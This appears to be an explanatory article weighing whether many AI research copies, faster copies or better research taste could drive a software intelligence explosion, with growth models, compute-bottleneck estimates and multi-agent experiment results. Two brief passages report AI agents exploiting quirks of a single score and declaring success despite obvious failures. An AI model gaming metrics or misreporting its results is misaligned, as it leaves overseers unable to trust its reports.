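Suppose the company makes its researchers ten times faster instead of hiring ten times as many. The same people then do the same work in a tenth of the time, including the steps that must be done in sequence, with no extra duplication or coordination. At λ = 0.5, having ten times as many researchers makes progress about 3.2 times as fast, while making them ten times faster makes it up to ten times as fast.

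This difference is lost when speed and number are multiplied into a single total. In Forethought's example, 30 AI systems at 30 times human speed count as 900 times the labour of one researcher. At λ = 0.5, 900 systems working at human speed would make progress 30 times as fast as one researcher, while 30 systems at 30 times human speed would make it about 160 times as fast, if nothing else slowed them down. At the same λ, a company would gain by doubling the speed of its AI systems even if it could then run only a third as many.

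But thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. A researcher who spends half of each day waiting for experiments could get at most twice as much done by thinking faster. Speed therefore has the largest advantage over numbers in work such as writing code or proving theorems, and a smaller one where researchers need results from slow experiments before they can decide what to do next.

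*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. A normal company has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. A slow one has 800 ordinary researchers and a week. An automated one has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the world's 100 best, and 50 years, to represent a year of work by AI systems that think 50 times as fast as humans. Readers who expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one should, by similar reasoning, expect the automated one to achieve far more.

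One objection in the comments on the post is that AI companies have adapted their methods to the present mix of people and chips. The slow company would flounder today, but it might do much better in an industry that had always worked under its constraints. The comparison also changes number, speed and quality at once, so even a wide win for the automated company wouldn't show whether it needs all 200,000 researchers.

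### More capable copies

Large numbers can make up for low ability when each copy makes an independent attempt and somebody can tell which attempt is best. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the statistics. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million is about 4.9 better. So a model whose typical attempt was 2.4 standard deviations better could do with 100 attempts what the weaker model did with a million.

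The weaker model can still be the better choice if it is cheap enough, since a million of its attempts may cost less than 100 by the stronger model. But this assumes that judging the attempts is free and reliable. If a person had to read every attempt, or if telling a good idea from a bad one were the hard part of the job, making a million attempts would mostly add checking work.

The standard growth model adds up all research labour into one total. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it does seem wrong for the work that made Radford famous, but less so for the many hours of testing and debugging that go into any model.

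Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks. AI systems can progress by becoming able to do a larger share of the tasks, or by doing more work per unit of compute on the tasks they can already do. Adding copies has the same effect as doing more work per unit of compute, and the benefit is limited while people have to do the remaining tasks. Tadepalli's equations and central assumptions imply that a company with unlimited copies would get about six times the research output of its human staff if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90 per cent.

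The number of AI copies also limits the benefit of making AI more capable. Suppose a company has 3,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to 2,000 more. In this model, the company gains nothing from increasing the share of tasks AI can do beyond 40 per cent, because it has too few copies to cover the extra tasks.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, which means that r, which Tadepalli estimates separately for each, must be above 1 for both. The central estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks that AI can do, but only 1.07 for the work it does per unit of compute. Both estimates have wide error ranges that extend below 1. An explosion happens in 49 per cent of the simulations, and the supply of AI labour is the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of them.

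This is one of the better arguments for large numbers, since it suggests that AI may learn to do most research tasks before companies can run enough of it. But the model treats each task as something AI either can or can't do. It assumes that once AI can do a task, enough copies can replace any person at it, so the comparison with Radford applies again to each task. Chan and colleagues note that if mediocre researchers can't replace a genius, gains in ability would add more to the workforce than their calculation allows, and r would be higher than it appears.

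### Research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasters behind AI 2027, predicts that improvements in research taste would be the main cause of any software-driven intelligence explosion. It defines research taste as how good a researcher is at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

The AI Futures Model multiplies research taste by the rate at which a company can run experiments. That rate grows with only about the square root of the number of coders (λ ≈ 0.5), and a shortage of experiment compute eventually limits it further. Better taste makes every experiment more informative, so doubling it doubles research effort with the same staff and chips. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. To get the same speedup by adding coders, a company would need about 14 times as many,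 even with unlimited compute.

In this model, improvements in taste alone can make progress accelerate, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. This happens if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Under one forecaster's settings, the chance of this is 38 per cent, but the forecasters describe many of the settings as intuitive guesses. The model's estimates are least certain beyond the human range. Extending the curve to a researcher nine standard deviations above the median gives about 50 times the median taste, and nobody knows whether experiments that much more valuable exist.

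The model may also understate the value of the best human researchers, because it averages taste across the staff. A few people with good judgement often decide what hundreds of others work on. In an interview quoted in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that many researchers have long lists of ideas they want to try. The hard part is choosing among them with poor information, because a change that helps a small model can harm a large one.

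AI systems still seem to be worse than people at judging research proposals. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares models' judgements of AI safety research proposals with those of human researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the reference judgements 60 per cent of the time when it thought for as long as it could, and 48 per cent when it thought briefly. Researchers who hadn't helped to set those judgements agreed with them 68 per cent of the time. The humans' lead is small, and their score also shows how little experts agree about what good research taste is.

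*LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* uses a different measure, how quickly papers gather citations. Citations are easier to count than expert opinions, but they also depend on how famous the authors are and how fashionable the topic is. Neither benchmark shows how much worse a company's research would be if AI systems chose its experiments.

If research taste is the scarce skill, a company might need only a few AI systems that have it. They could choose the experiments while many cheaper systems wrote the code, ran the tests and reported back. A small group of good human researchers could choose the experiments until AI taste caught up, so a large AI workforce might be useful well before any AI system was a great scientist. But those researchers could then become the bottleneck.

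### Is there a ceiling on useful researchers?

In the standard growth models, a λ below 1 still allows progress of any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is where the models go wrong. For example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

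An accurate simulator of the production line would help, because engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets researchers divide up their work, do it at the same time and usefully recombine it. Anthropic's tools for coordinating teams of agents are another example. A company's effective research input is then the smaller of the research input it has and the amount it can use at once. If it could use the equivalent of at most 50,000 researchers at once, it would progress no faster with 20 million than with 50,000.

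Trammell distinguishes three cases by how quickly better technology raises the ceiling. The percentages in the table are illustrative and use the earlier growth model with r = 1.39. In that model, each doubling of software quality doubles the AI workforce, but it also takes 65 per cent more research effort to keep the growth rate steady.

| How the ceiling changes | Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software quality | Result |
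| --- | --- | --- |
| It keeps up with the AI workforce | 100% or more | an explosion, as in the standard model |
| It lags behind the workforce but outpaces the growing difficulty of research | between 65% and 100% | an explosion, but a slower one |
| It only keeps up with the growing difficulty | 65% | faster growth than before, with no further acceleration |

If the ceiling rose by less than 65 per cent, growth would slow. Self-sustaining acceleration still requires an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 is no longer enough, because it also depends on how quickly companies learn to use more researchers at once. Raising the ceiling is a research problem too, with the same limits as any other.

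Trammell argues against the idea that a company with enough chips could run every experiment at once and keep the best result. In an extreme example, a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all with current technology would take a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe. More realistic research plans are limited by what Trammell calls serial depth. Each training run contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but don't shorten the sequence inside each one.

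At any given time, there is almost certainly a limit to how many researchers can be used productively. The important dispute is whether that limit is in the thousands or the hundreds of millions, and Trammell gives no figure. Trammell thinks that methods for using researchers have usually improved fast enough in the past that progress was limited more by a shortage of researchers than by those methods. But organisations had plenty of time to adapt. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, and after full automation an AI workforce could grow as much in months or years.

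To find the ceiling, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. One possible problem is improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Fixing the time helps separate two effects that are mixed together in historical data: extra researchers working in parallel add less and less, and a problem gets harder as people make progress on it. Researchers could see at what population size the agents start mostly duplicating one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

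Some experiments have already come close to this design. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four parallel agents did no better than one on a similar small training program, whereas *Agensh* (2026) found that results on one software task kept improving slowly up to 1,024 agents. A low ceiling for NanoGPT wouldn't prove a low ceiling for frontier research, which has many more separate problems. The experiment would be more informative about whether people can raise the ceiling by building better tools, which is the second effect of investment.

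A low ceiling on the gains from adding researchers would favour a small, capable workforce. A company that had reached the ceiling could not speed up research by running more copies, but it could still do so by improving each researcher's taste, which Trammell counts as a separate way for automation to accelerate research.

### Copies that think alike

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the same background information, and they can read one another's code and experiment logs without years of training. They also presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Trammell expects these advantages to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. Coordination can also require few tokens. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent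 that directed the others used at most about half a per cent of the total.

But the copies' similarity also gives them the same biases. Trammell suggests that 100 Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. Sharing findings indiscriminately can make this worse. According to *AReaL-RSI* (2026), it can make agents settle on one approach too early, and teams did better when their members had specialised roles as well as shared findings.

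Suppose many copies of an AI system attempt the same problem. Half of the variation in the quality of their attempts comes from something all copies share, such as a blind spot, and half is independent. The best of a million attempts would then be only about as good as the best of 2,000 independent ones. Adding another million copies would improve the best attempt by about 0.1 standard deviations. Keeping the original million but reducing the shared part from 50 to 40 per cent would improve it by about 0.3.

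Human researchers also share blind spots, since they attend the same universities and read the same papers. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one commenter asked how a collective of AI agents would notice possibilities it wasn't considering. The respondent said that if AI systems are as good as the best human researchers, this is no harder for them than for people, and that AI systems could more easily run experiments on their own methods. The respondent also conceded that the first systems able to automate research might think less flexibly than people but make up for it with speed and knowledge.

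Trammell expects that companies could eventually make teams of AI copies more varied than human teams by training the copies differently and letting them learn from different experiences. This would make coordination somewhat harder, because the copies would no longer start with the same knowledge and habits. But for a company that already had a million copies, varying them would probably still be a better use of effort than finding the chips for a million more.

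## Does computing power for experiments limit what a larger AI workforce can do?

A larger or more varied AI workforce would have more ideas, but those ideas still have to be tested. In AI research that usually means training a model with and without the change, which takes chips. Suppose a company sets aside 600,000 chips for experiments. That is 200 chips per researcher if it has 3,000 researchers, but only three chips for every ten researchers if it has 2 million AI researchers, without accounting for the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves.

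Tom Davidson sets out this objection and tries to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to the objection, researchers have to run experiments because they can't work out in advance which methods will succeed. Better researchers waste less compute, but only until the experiments are about as efficient as they can be. After that, the available compute limits how fast research can go, and progress slows because later ideas are harder to find and need more experiments.

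### How much can extra labour do with the same chips?

Economists usually state the objection with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. When σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, adding labour alone cannot raise the pace above a fixed limit.

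Davidson works through an example with equal weights (α = 0.5), compute fixed at today's level and ρ = −0.2, so that σ is about 0.83. If today's labour and compute both count as 1, the pace is

[0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

With ten times the labour, L^(−0.2) is 0.63, the bracket is 0.815 and the pace is 2.8. As labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32.

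| Research labour | Pace of progress |
| --- | --- |
| today's | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 6 |
| 1,000 times | 10 |
| 1 million times | 24 |
| unlimited | 32 |

Each added researcher helps most while the workforce is only a few times its original size. If a company has 1,000 researchers, adding another 1,000 raises its research pace by 40 per cent. Going from 10,000 researchers to a million raises the pace from 2.8 to 10 times the original, but each added researcher contributes only about a fiftieth as much as each of the first 1,000 added. Reaching half of the ceiling would take about 14,000 times the original labour. So if this example is roughly right, a modest AI workforce would capture a useful part of the available gain, and going from thousands of AI researchers to millions would bring much less per added researcher.

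The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, and at −0.15 it is about 100. Researchers at Epoch AI have used −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing and gives a ceiling of about 6. With that ceiling, a year's worth of progress would take at least two months, however many AI researchers a company ran.

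Davidson thinks the value for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing figures come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AI might multiply research labour by thousands. Studies that cover longer periods also tend to find that labour replaces capital more easily, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. The formula also includes the number of workers but not their ability. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

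Davidson also argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given how much researchers say they could do with abundant labour. This argument is weaker than the others because the height of the ceiling is what the two sides disagree about. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research instead of using a value estimated for factories. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the amount of research compute.

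Whitfill and Wu's method relies on how companies respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade. Companies should therefore have bought much more compute per employee if compute and labour replace each other easily, but hardly any more if research needs the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu found that compute per employee rose steeply, and estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute and that compute does not cap what a larger AI workforce can do.

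They then tried a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Frontier training runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though a unit of compute became cheaper. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

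The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, frontier training runs become 100 times larger, and a company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. If we measure the company's research inputs in compute, the ratio of compute to researchers rose a hundredfold after a tenfold price change, so σ is 2. If we instead count experiments at frontier scale, each one now costs ten times as much relative to a researcher, but the company runs as many per researcher as before, so σ is 0.

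The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, which can't be determined from the available data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a 2024 report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training and applied that ratio to every company in every year. By their own account, this comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and if it did change, their second estimate could be badly wrong. The first version has better data behind it, but taking the size of training runs into account completely changed its answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version described research correctly.

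Some of their checks also weaken the first result:

| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting large experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the results qualitatively similar throughout. But the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, and the estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so it isn't clearly above 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

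### What scarce compute does to the threshold

Whitfill and Wu also work out what each value of σ means for a software-driven explosion once AI systems can replace human researchers. In terms of the returns to research effort, r, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when r is above 1, as in the simpler model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to be above 1.
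- If σ is below 1, it happens only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The last condition rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large burst. In Davidson's example, σ is below 1, and progress can still become many times faster before chips limit it.

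Ho and Whitfill's correction for scarce compute assumes the middle case and divides their estimates of r by three. They put compute's share of research spending at between 59 and 75 per cent and used two-thirds, leaving one-third for labour. Doubling labour alone then raises research effort by only 26 per cent, because 2 to the power of one-third is 1.26, so doubling the effort takes three doublings of labour. The correction lowers their central estimates from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.4 to 0.63. The top of the interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07.

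On those central figures no AI workforce is large enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though more AI researchers would still speed research up.

The adjustment assumes a fixed supply of experiments, which Davidson disputes. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs to the production function doubles research effort, whatever σ is, so the condition goes back to r above 1.

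But that works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, better software doesn't help. Chan and colleagues note that it makes the experiments and the training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so a company that has enough computing power for 100 experiments at a hundredth of frontier size can still run only 100 after the software improves. Whether r should be divided by three or left alone therefore depends on whether fixed-ability experiments remain useful, the same unanswered question that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

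### Do useful experiments have to be large?

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2. Models that small may be unable to learn these things, in which case the experiments would show nothing, however many a company ran. On the other hand, researchers have long used series of small training runs to predict how well much larger ones will perform. Chan and colleagues cite this as evidence that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible, and suggest that more research could improve it.

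Davidson's best argument here comes from the past ten years, when frontier training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect fit this account. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the stock of AI chips recently grew about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of possible near-frontier experiments would fall by roughly a quarter every year.

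This is good evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers rose quickly over the same period and may have made up for the missing experiments. Some of the measured progress may also have depended on the growth in compute. Epoch AI considers the case for that kind of bottleneck suggestive but empirically shaky, and sees plausible ways for automated researchers to get around the bottleneck.

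A company could also stop pursuing larger training runs. Another participant in the same discussion imagined AI researchers who optimise for a run of about 10²⁵ operations, perhaps a thousandth of the training compute they could otherwise use, so that they can run many experiments near that size. The participant estimated that making up for the smaller run would take a little over four years of algorithmic progress at today's pace. At 20 times that pace it would take under three months, but at three times it would take well over a year, which makes the plan look much less attractive.

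Some routes to better AI need few large experiments. AI researchers could improve the software around a model, produce better training data or find better ways to prompt it. Davidson points out that limited compute stops an intelligence explosion only if it blocks every route, since a company will use whichever one makes the best use of abundant labour. This leaves open how much the routes that need few large experiments can improve AI before they stop yielding gains.

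Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. He expects the bottlenecks to matter little at first and possibly a great deal later.

### Can AI researchers save compute?

Researchers can substitute labour for compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run, stopping hopeless ones early and avoiding mistakes. Recent tests of AI agents suggest that this could save a lot of compute. *ComputeWise* (2026) gave research tasks to eight models from leading companies and recorded how they used a simulated AI chip. Only 52 per cent of the chip time went to work needed for the answer. Removing all the waste would therefore almost double the number of useful experiments on the same hardware, though a company could make that gain only once.

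In one run, the agent's tokens cost about $2, and the chip time would have cost about $520 at cloud prices. If more careful thought had halved the chip time, the company could have spent 130 times as much on tokens and broken even. But such savings aren't automatic. *ComputeWise* cites other researchers who found that agents scored lower when reminded to use their hardware, and that a tool for running jobs in parallel made results worse.

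*Athanor* (2026) describes a system that wastes much less. Its agents spent four days looking for better ways to train a model after its initial training. The project cost about $11,800, with 9 per cent spent on running the agents and the rest on chip time. The agents spent most of their time waiting for jobs to finish, and less than 1 per cent of chip time was lost waiting for an agent. Adding more agents without adding chips would have achieved little unless the new agents chose better experiments.

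How well agents choose experiments seems to matter a lot. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train a model, and people then rated the results. Agents that used more chip time did no better (correlation −0.21). Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 hours each. This shows that a better researcher can make up for having far less compute, at least on a task of this size. Because the agents differed in ability, any one of them might still have done better with more compute.

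### Would fewer researchers slow progress down?

Chan and colleagues expect that progress would slow dramatically if researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is also an argument for a large speed-up, because if progress depends that much on labour, it might also accelerate greatly with more or faster researchers.

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* develops this idea with three imaginary companies. Each has total compute equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year, so the slow company has 500 million chips for its one week. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the normal company would match the slow one's progress in at most a tenth of its year. The automated company improves on the normal one in speed, numbers and quality by at least as much as the normal one improves on the slow one, so it should progress at least ten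 times faster than the normal one. His best guess is about 20 times.

The production function can be used to check whether this reasoning works for numbers alone. The table keeps compute fixed, gives the two inputs equal weight and changes only the amount of labour:

| σ | A tenth of the labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 times slower | 3.2 times faster | 32 times faster |
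| 0.83 | 3.6 times slower | 2.8 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 0.71 | 4.1 times slower | 2.4 times faster | 4.9 times faster |
| 0.5 | 5.5 times slower | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |

The bottom row shows the largest slowdown from losing researchers and the smallest speedup from adding them. So somebody who believes in a severe compute bottleneck can agree with Chan and colleagues about the slowdown and still expect a million AI researchers to add almost nothing. Although a large slowdown is good evidence that researchers matter today, it does little to show that having many more of them would help.

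Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate the objection that cutting research labour could slow progress sharply even if adding more would barely help. They compare it to growing wheat on a fixed amount of land, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it. They reply that it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from labour ran out at the level of today's researchers. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly could make the same argument about their own companies, and they would be wrong. Research compute has also grown more than 10 million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, so AI research has worked with very different mixes of researchers and computing power.

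It isn't entirely a coincidence, though, because companies choose their mix of researchers and chips. A company with far too few researchers for its chips would hire more until the two were roughly in balance, and if it kept hiring past that point, a shortage of chips would start to limit its research. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that companies can't buy researchers who are much faster or much better than the ones they have, at any price. This is a good reply for speed and quality, which no company has been able to adjust, but it has little force for the number of researchers, which companies adjust all the time. The analogy therefore supports the case for a few very capable or very fast AI researchers better than the case for a huge number of ordinary ones.

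As one participant in the discussion objected, the 10 million-fold growth in compute is also less impressive if large experiments are the scarce input, because their number didn't grow in the same way. Greenblatt and Lifland adjust for duplicated work by making the cut in staff only fivefold and the increase 50-fold, but they don't similarly adjust for the size of experiments.

### What AI researchers expected

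Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about whether computing power for experiments would limit a larger AI workforce. The interviewers asked them to imagine Forethought's version of full automation, in which each employee has 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, supplying 900 times the labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on extra chips so that they didn't use any of it.

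| Researcher | Progress at the usual pace, and time needed with the copies | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times, rising to 5 or 10 |

Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments were already queuing for compute. Forethought sums up their answers as a speed-up of between two and 20 times. The growth model gave such a workforce about 160 times the usual pace (at λ = 0.5), so the researchers expected bottlenecks to remove most of the possible gain. In the production function with equal weights, a speed-up of two to 20 times corresponds to a σ of between about 0.5 and 0.93, which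 is below 1.

The researchers disagreed widely about how much compute better work could save. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold. Estimates for eliminating bugs ranged from 5 per cent to fivefold, partly because some people counted a badly chosen question as a bug. Large runs seldom lose much time to coding errors, since researchers test the code on small runs first. Programming time is a bigger expense than chips in small experiments, so cheap AI labour would allow many more of them. But one researcher warned that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, learning from human feedback helps GPT-3 but might do nothing for GPT-2.

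The sample is very small, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks it leans towards people who expect fast progress. They answered before AI agents did much research, and several stressed how unsure they were. Still, they knew how companies used compute at the time, which the outside economists mostly had to guess.

### What would settle it

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of people would make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

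Asking about a doubling of researchers would probably reveal too little about σ. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays the same, twice as many researchers make progress 41 per cent faster when σ is 1 and 40 per cent faster when σ is 0.83, a difference no manager could detect. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress is 32 times as fast when σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast when it is 0.83. The difference becomes visible only when labour grows enormously and compute does not, and AI agents are the first researchers that anyone could add in such numbers.

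## What have small and large groups of AI agents achieved in research?

By late 2026, researchers had put groups of up to about 10,000 AI agents to work on a single problem. Few experiments varied only the number of agents, so the results are better evidence of what a group can do than of how many agents it needs.

### Fewer than ten agents

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left a single agent to improve nanochat, his small program for training language models. Over about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied those changes to a 24-layer model, which is still tiny by the standards of frontier companies, and they helped there too. The changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

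Karpathy had less success with a group of eight agents a few weeks earlier. He gave each agent one chip to run nanochat experiments, and concluded that the setup didn't work. The agents were good at carrying out a well-described idea but bad at coming up with one. One agent reported that a bigger network gives better results, which is already known to be true of most networks, and it didn't account for the longer training time.

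A better-organised team may do more. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes agents that form their own teams for long-running experiments. According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, the team found seven improvements in 93 experiments, lowering the error score of its starting configuration from 0.9777 to 0.9730. Autoresearch, apparently Karpathy's single-agent program, found none in 100. The team's advantage therefore didn't come from running more experiments, but it lowered the error score by only about half a per cent.

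The same system also developed a method for predicting how mutations affect proteins. On one dataset, the method raised the correlation between predictions and measurements from 0.747 to 0.840. The unchanged method raised the average correlation over 217 datasets from 0.657 to 0.700, a little under half the original gain.

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger experiment in April 2026, with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on an AI safety problem in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's often incorrect labels as well as it would from correct ones. On a scale where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means complete success, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000. People chose the problem and how to score it, and gave each agent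 a different starting direction.

The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics problems and 0.47 on new coding problems. But it made no statistically significant difference when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's training system. They suspected the agents had exploited peculiarities of the small models and datasets they were given. An agent that tests hundreds of ideas against one score will probably find some that improve only that score, and more agents would find more of them.

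Small groups did worse when they had to turn an idea into a finished paper, at least with 2025 models. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents, each responsible for a stage of research, working on four machine-learning ideas. Three of the four failed during implementation or evaluation. Recurring problems included agents declaring success despite obvious failures.

### Is a team better than one agent with the same budget?

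Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compares single agents with several kinds of team, using OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. The benefit of using a team depended mostly on the task. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, teams did 57 to 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents could study sales, costs and market data at the same time. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent at planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where making each item uses up materials and so every later step depends on the earlier ones.

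A Stanford study compared single agents with teams on the same computing budget and found that a single agent was almost always the best option or as good as the best. The study ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two tests of multi-step reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The single agent's advantage depends on keeping track of everything it has written, which language models do less reliably as the text gets longer.

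Some of the more impressive gains from teams come from using more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends others to look things up. Claude Research beat a single copy of Claude Opus 4 by 90 per cent on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. A single agent may not be able to use that many tokens well, so a team can be useful even if it is inefficient.

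*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) considers which tasks suit a team by treating a task as a network of steps, where each step can start only once the steps it depends on have finished. Suppose a project has 1,000 one-hour steps, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 100. One agent needs 1,000 hours. Ten agents need at most 190 hours if none of them sits idle while a step is ready, so adding the first nine agents saves at least 810 hours. A million agents still need 100 hours, so adding the other 999,990 saves at most 90 more.

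### Dozens or hundreds of agents on one project

Searching for security flaws suits a large group because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview looked for flaws in 15 open-source programs. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working independently, each with its own assigned section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

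About half of the group's finds were outside the sections that the independent agents had to search, so this result is weaker evidence for cooperation than it looks. Inside those sections, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. They found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common. The group had built its own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this sort of cooperation will outperform independent work in future. The underlying model also mattered a great deal, as a group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

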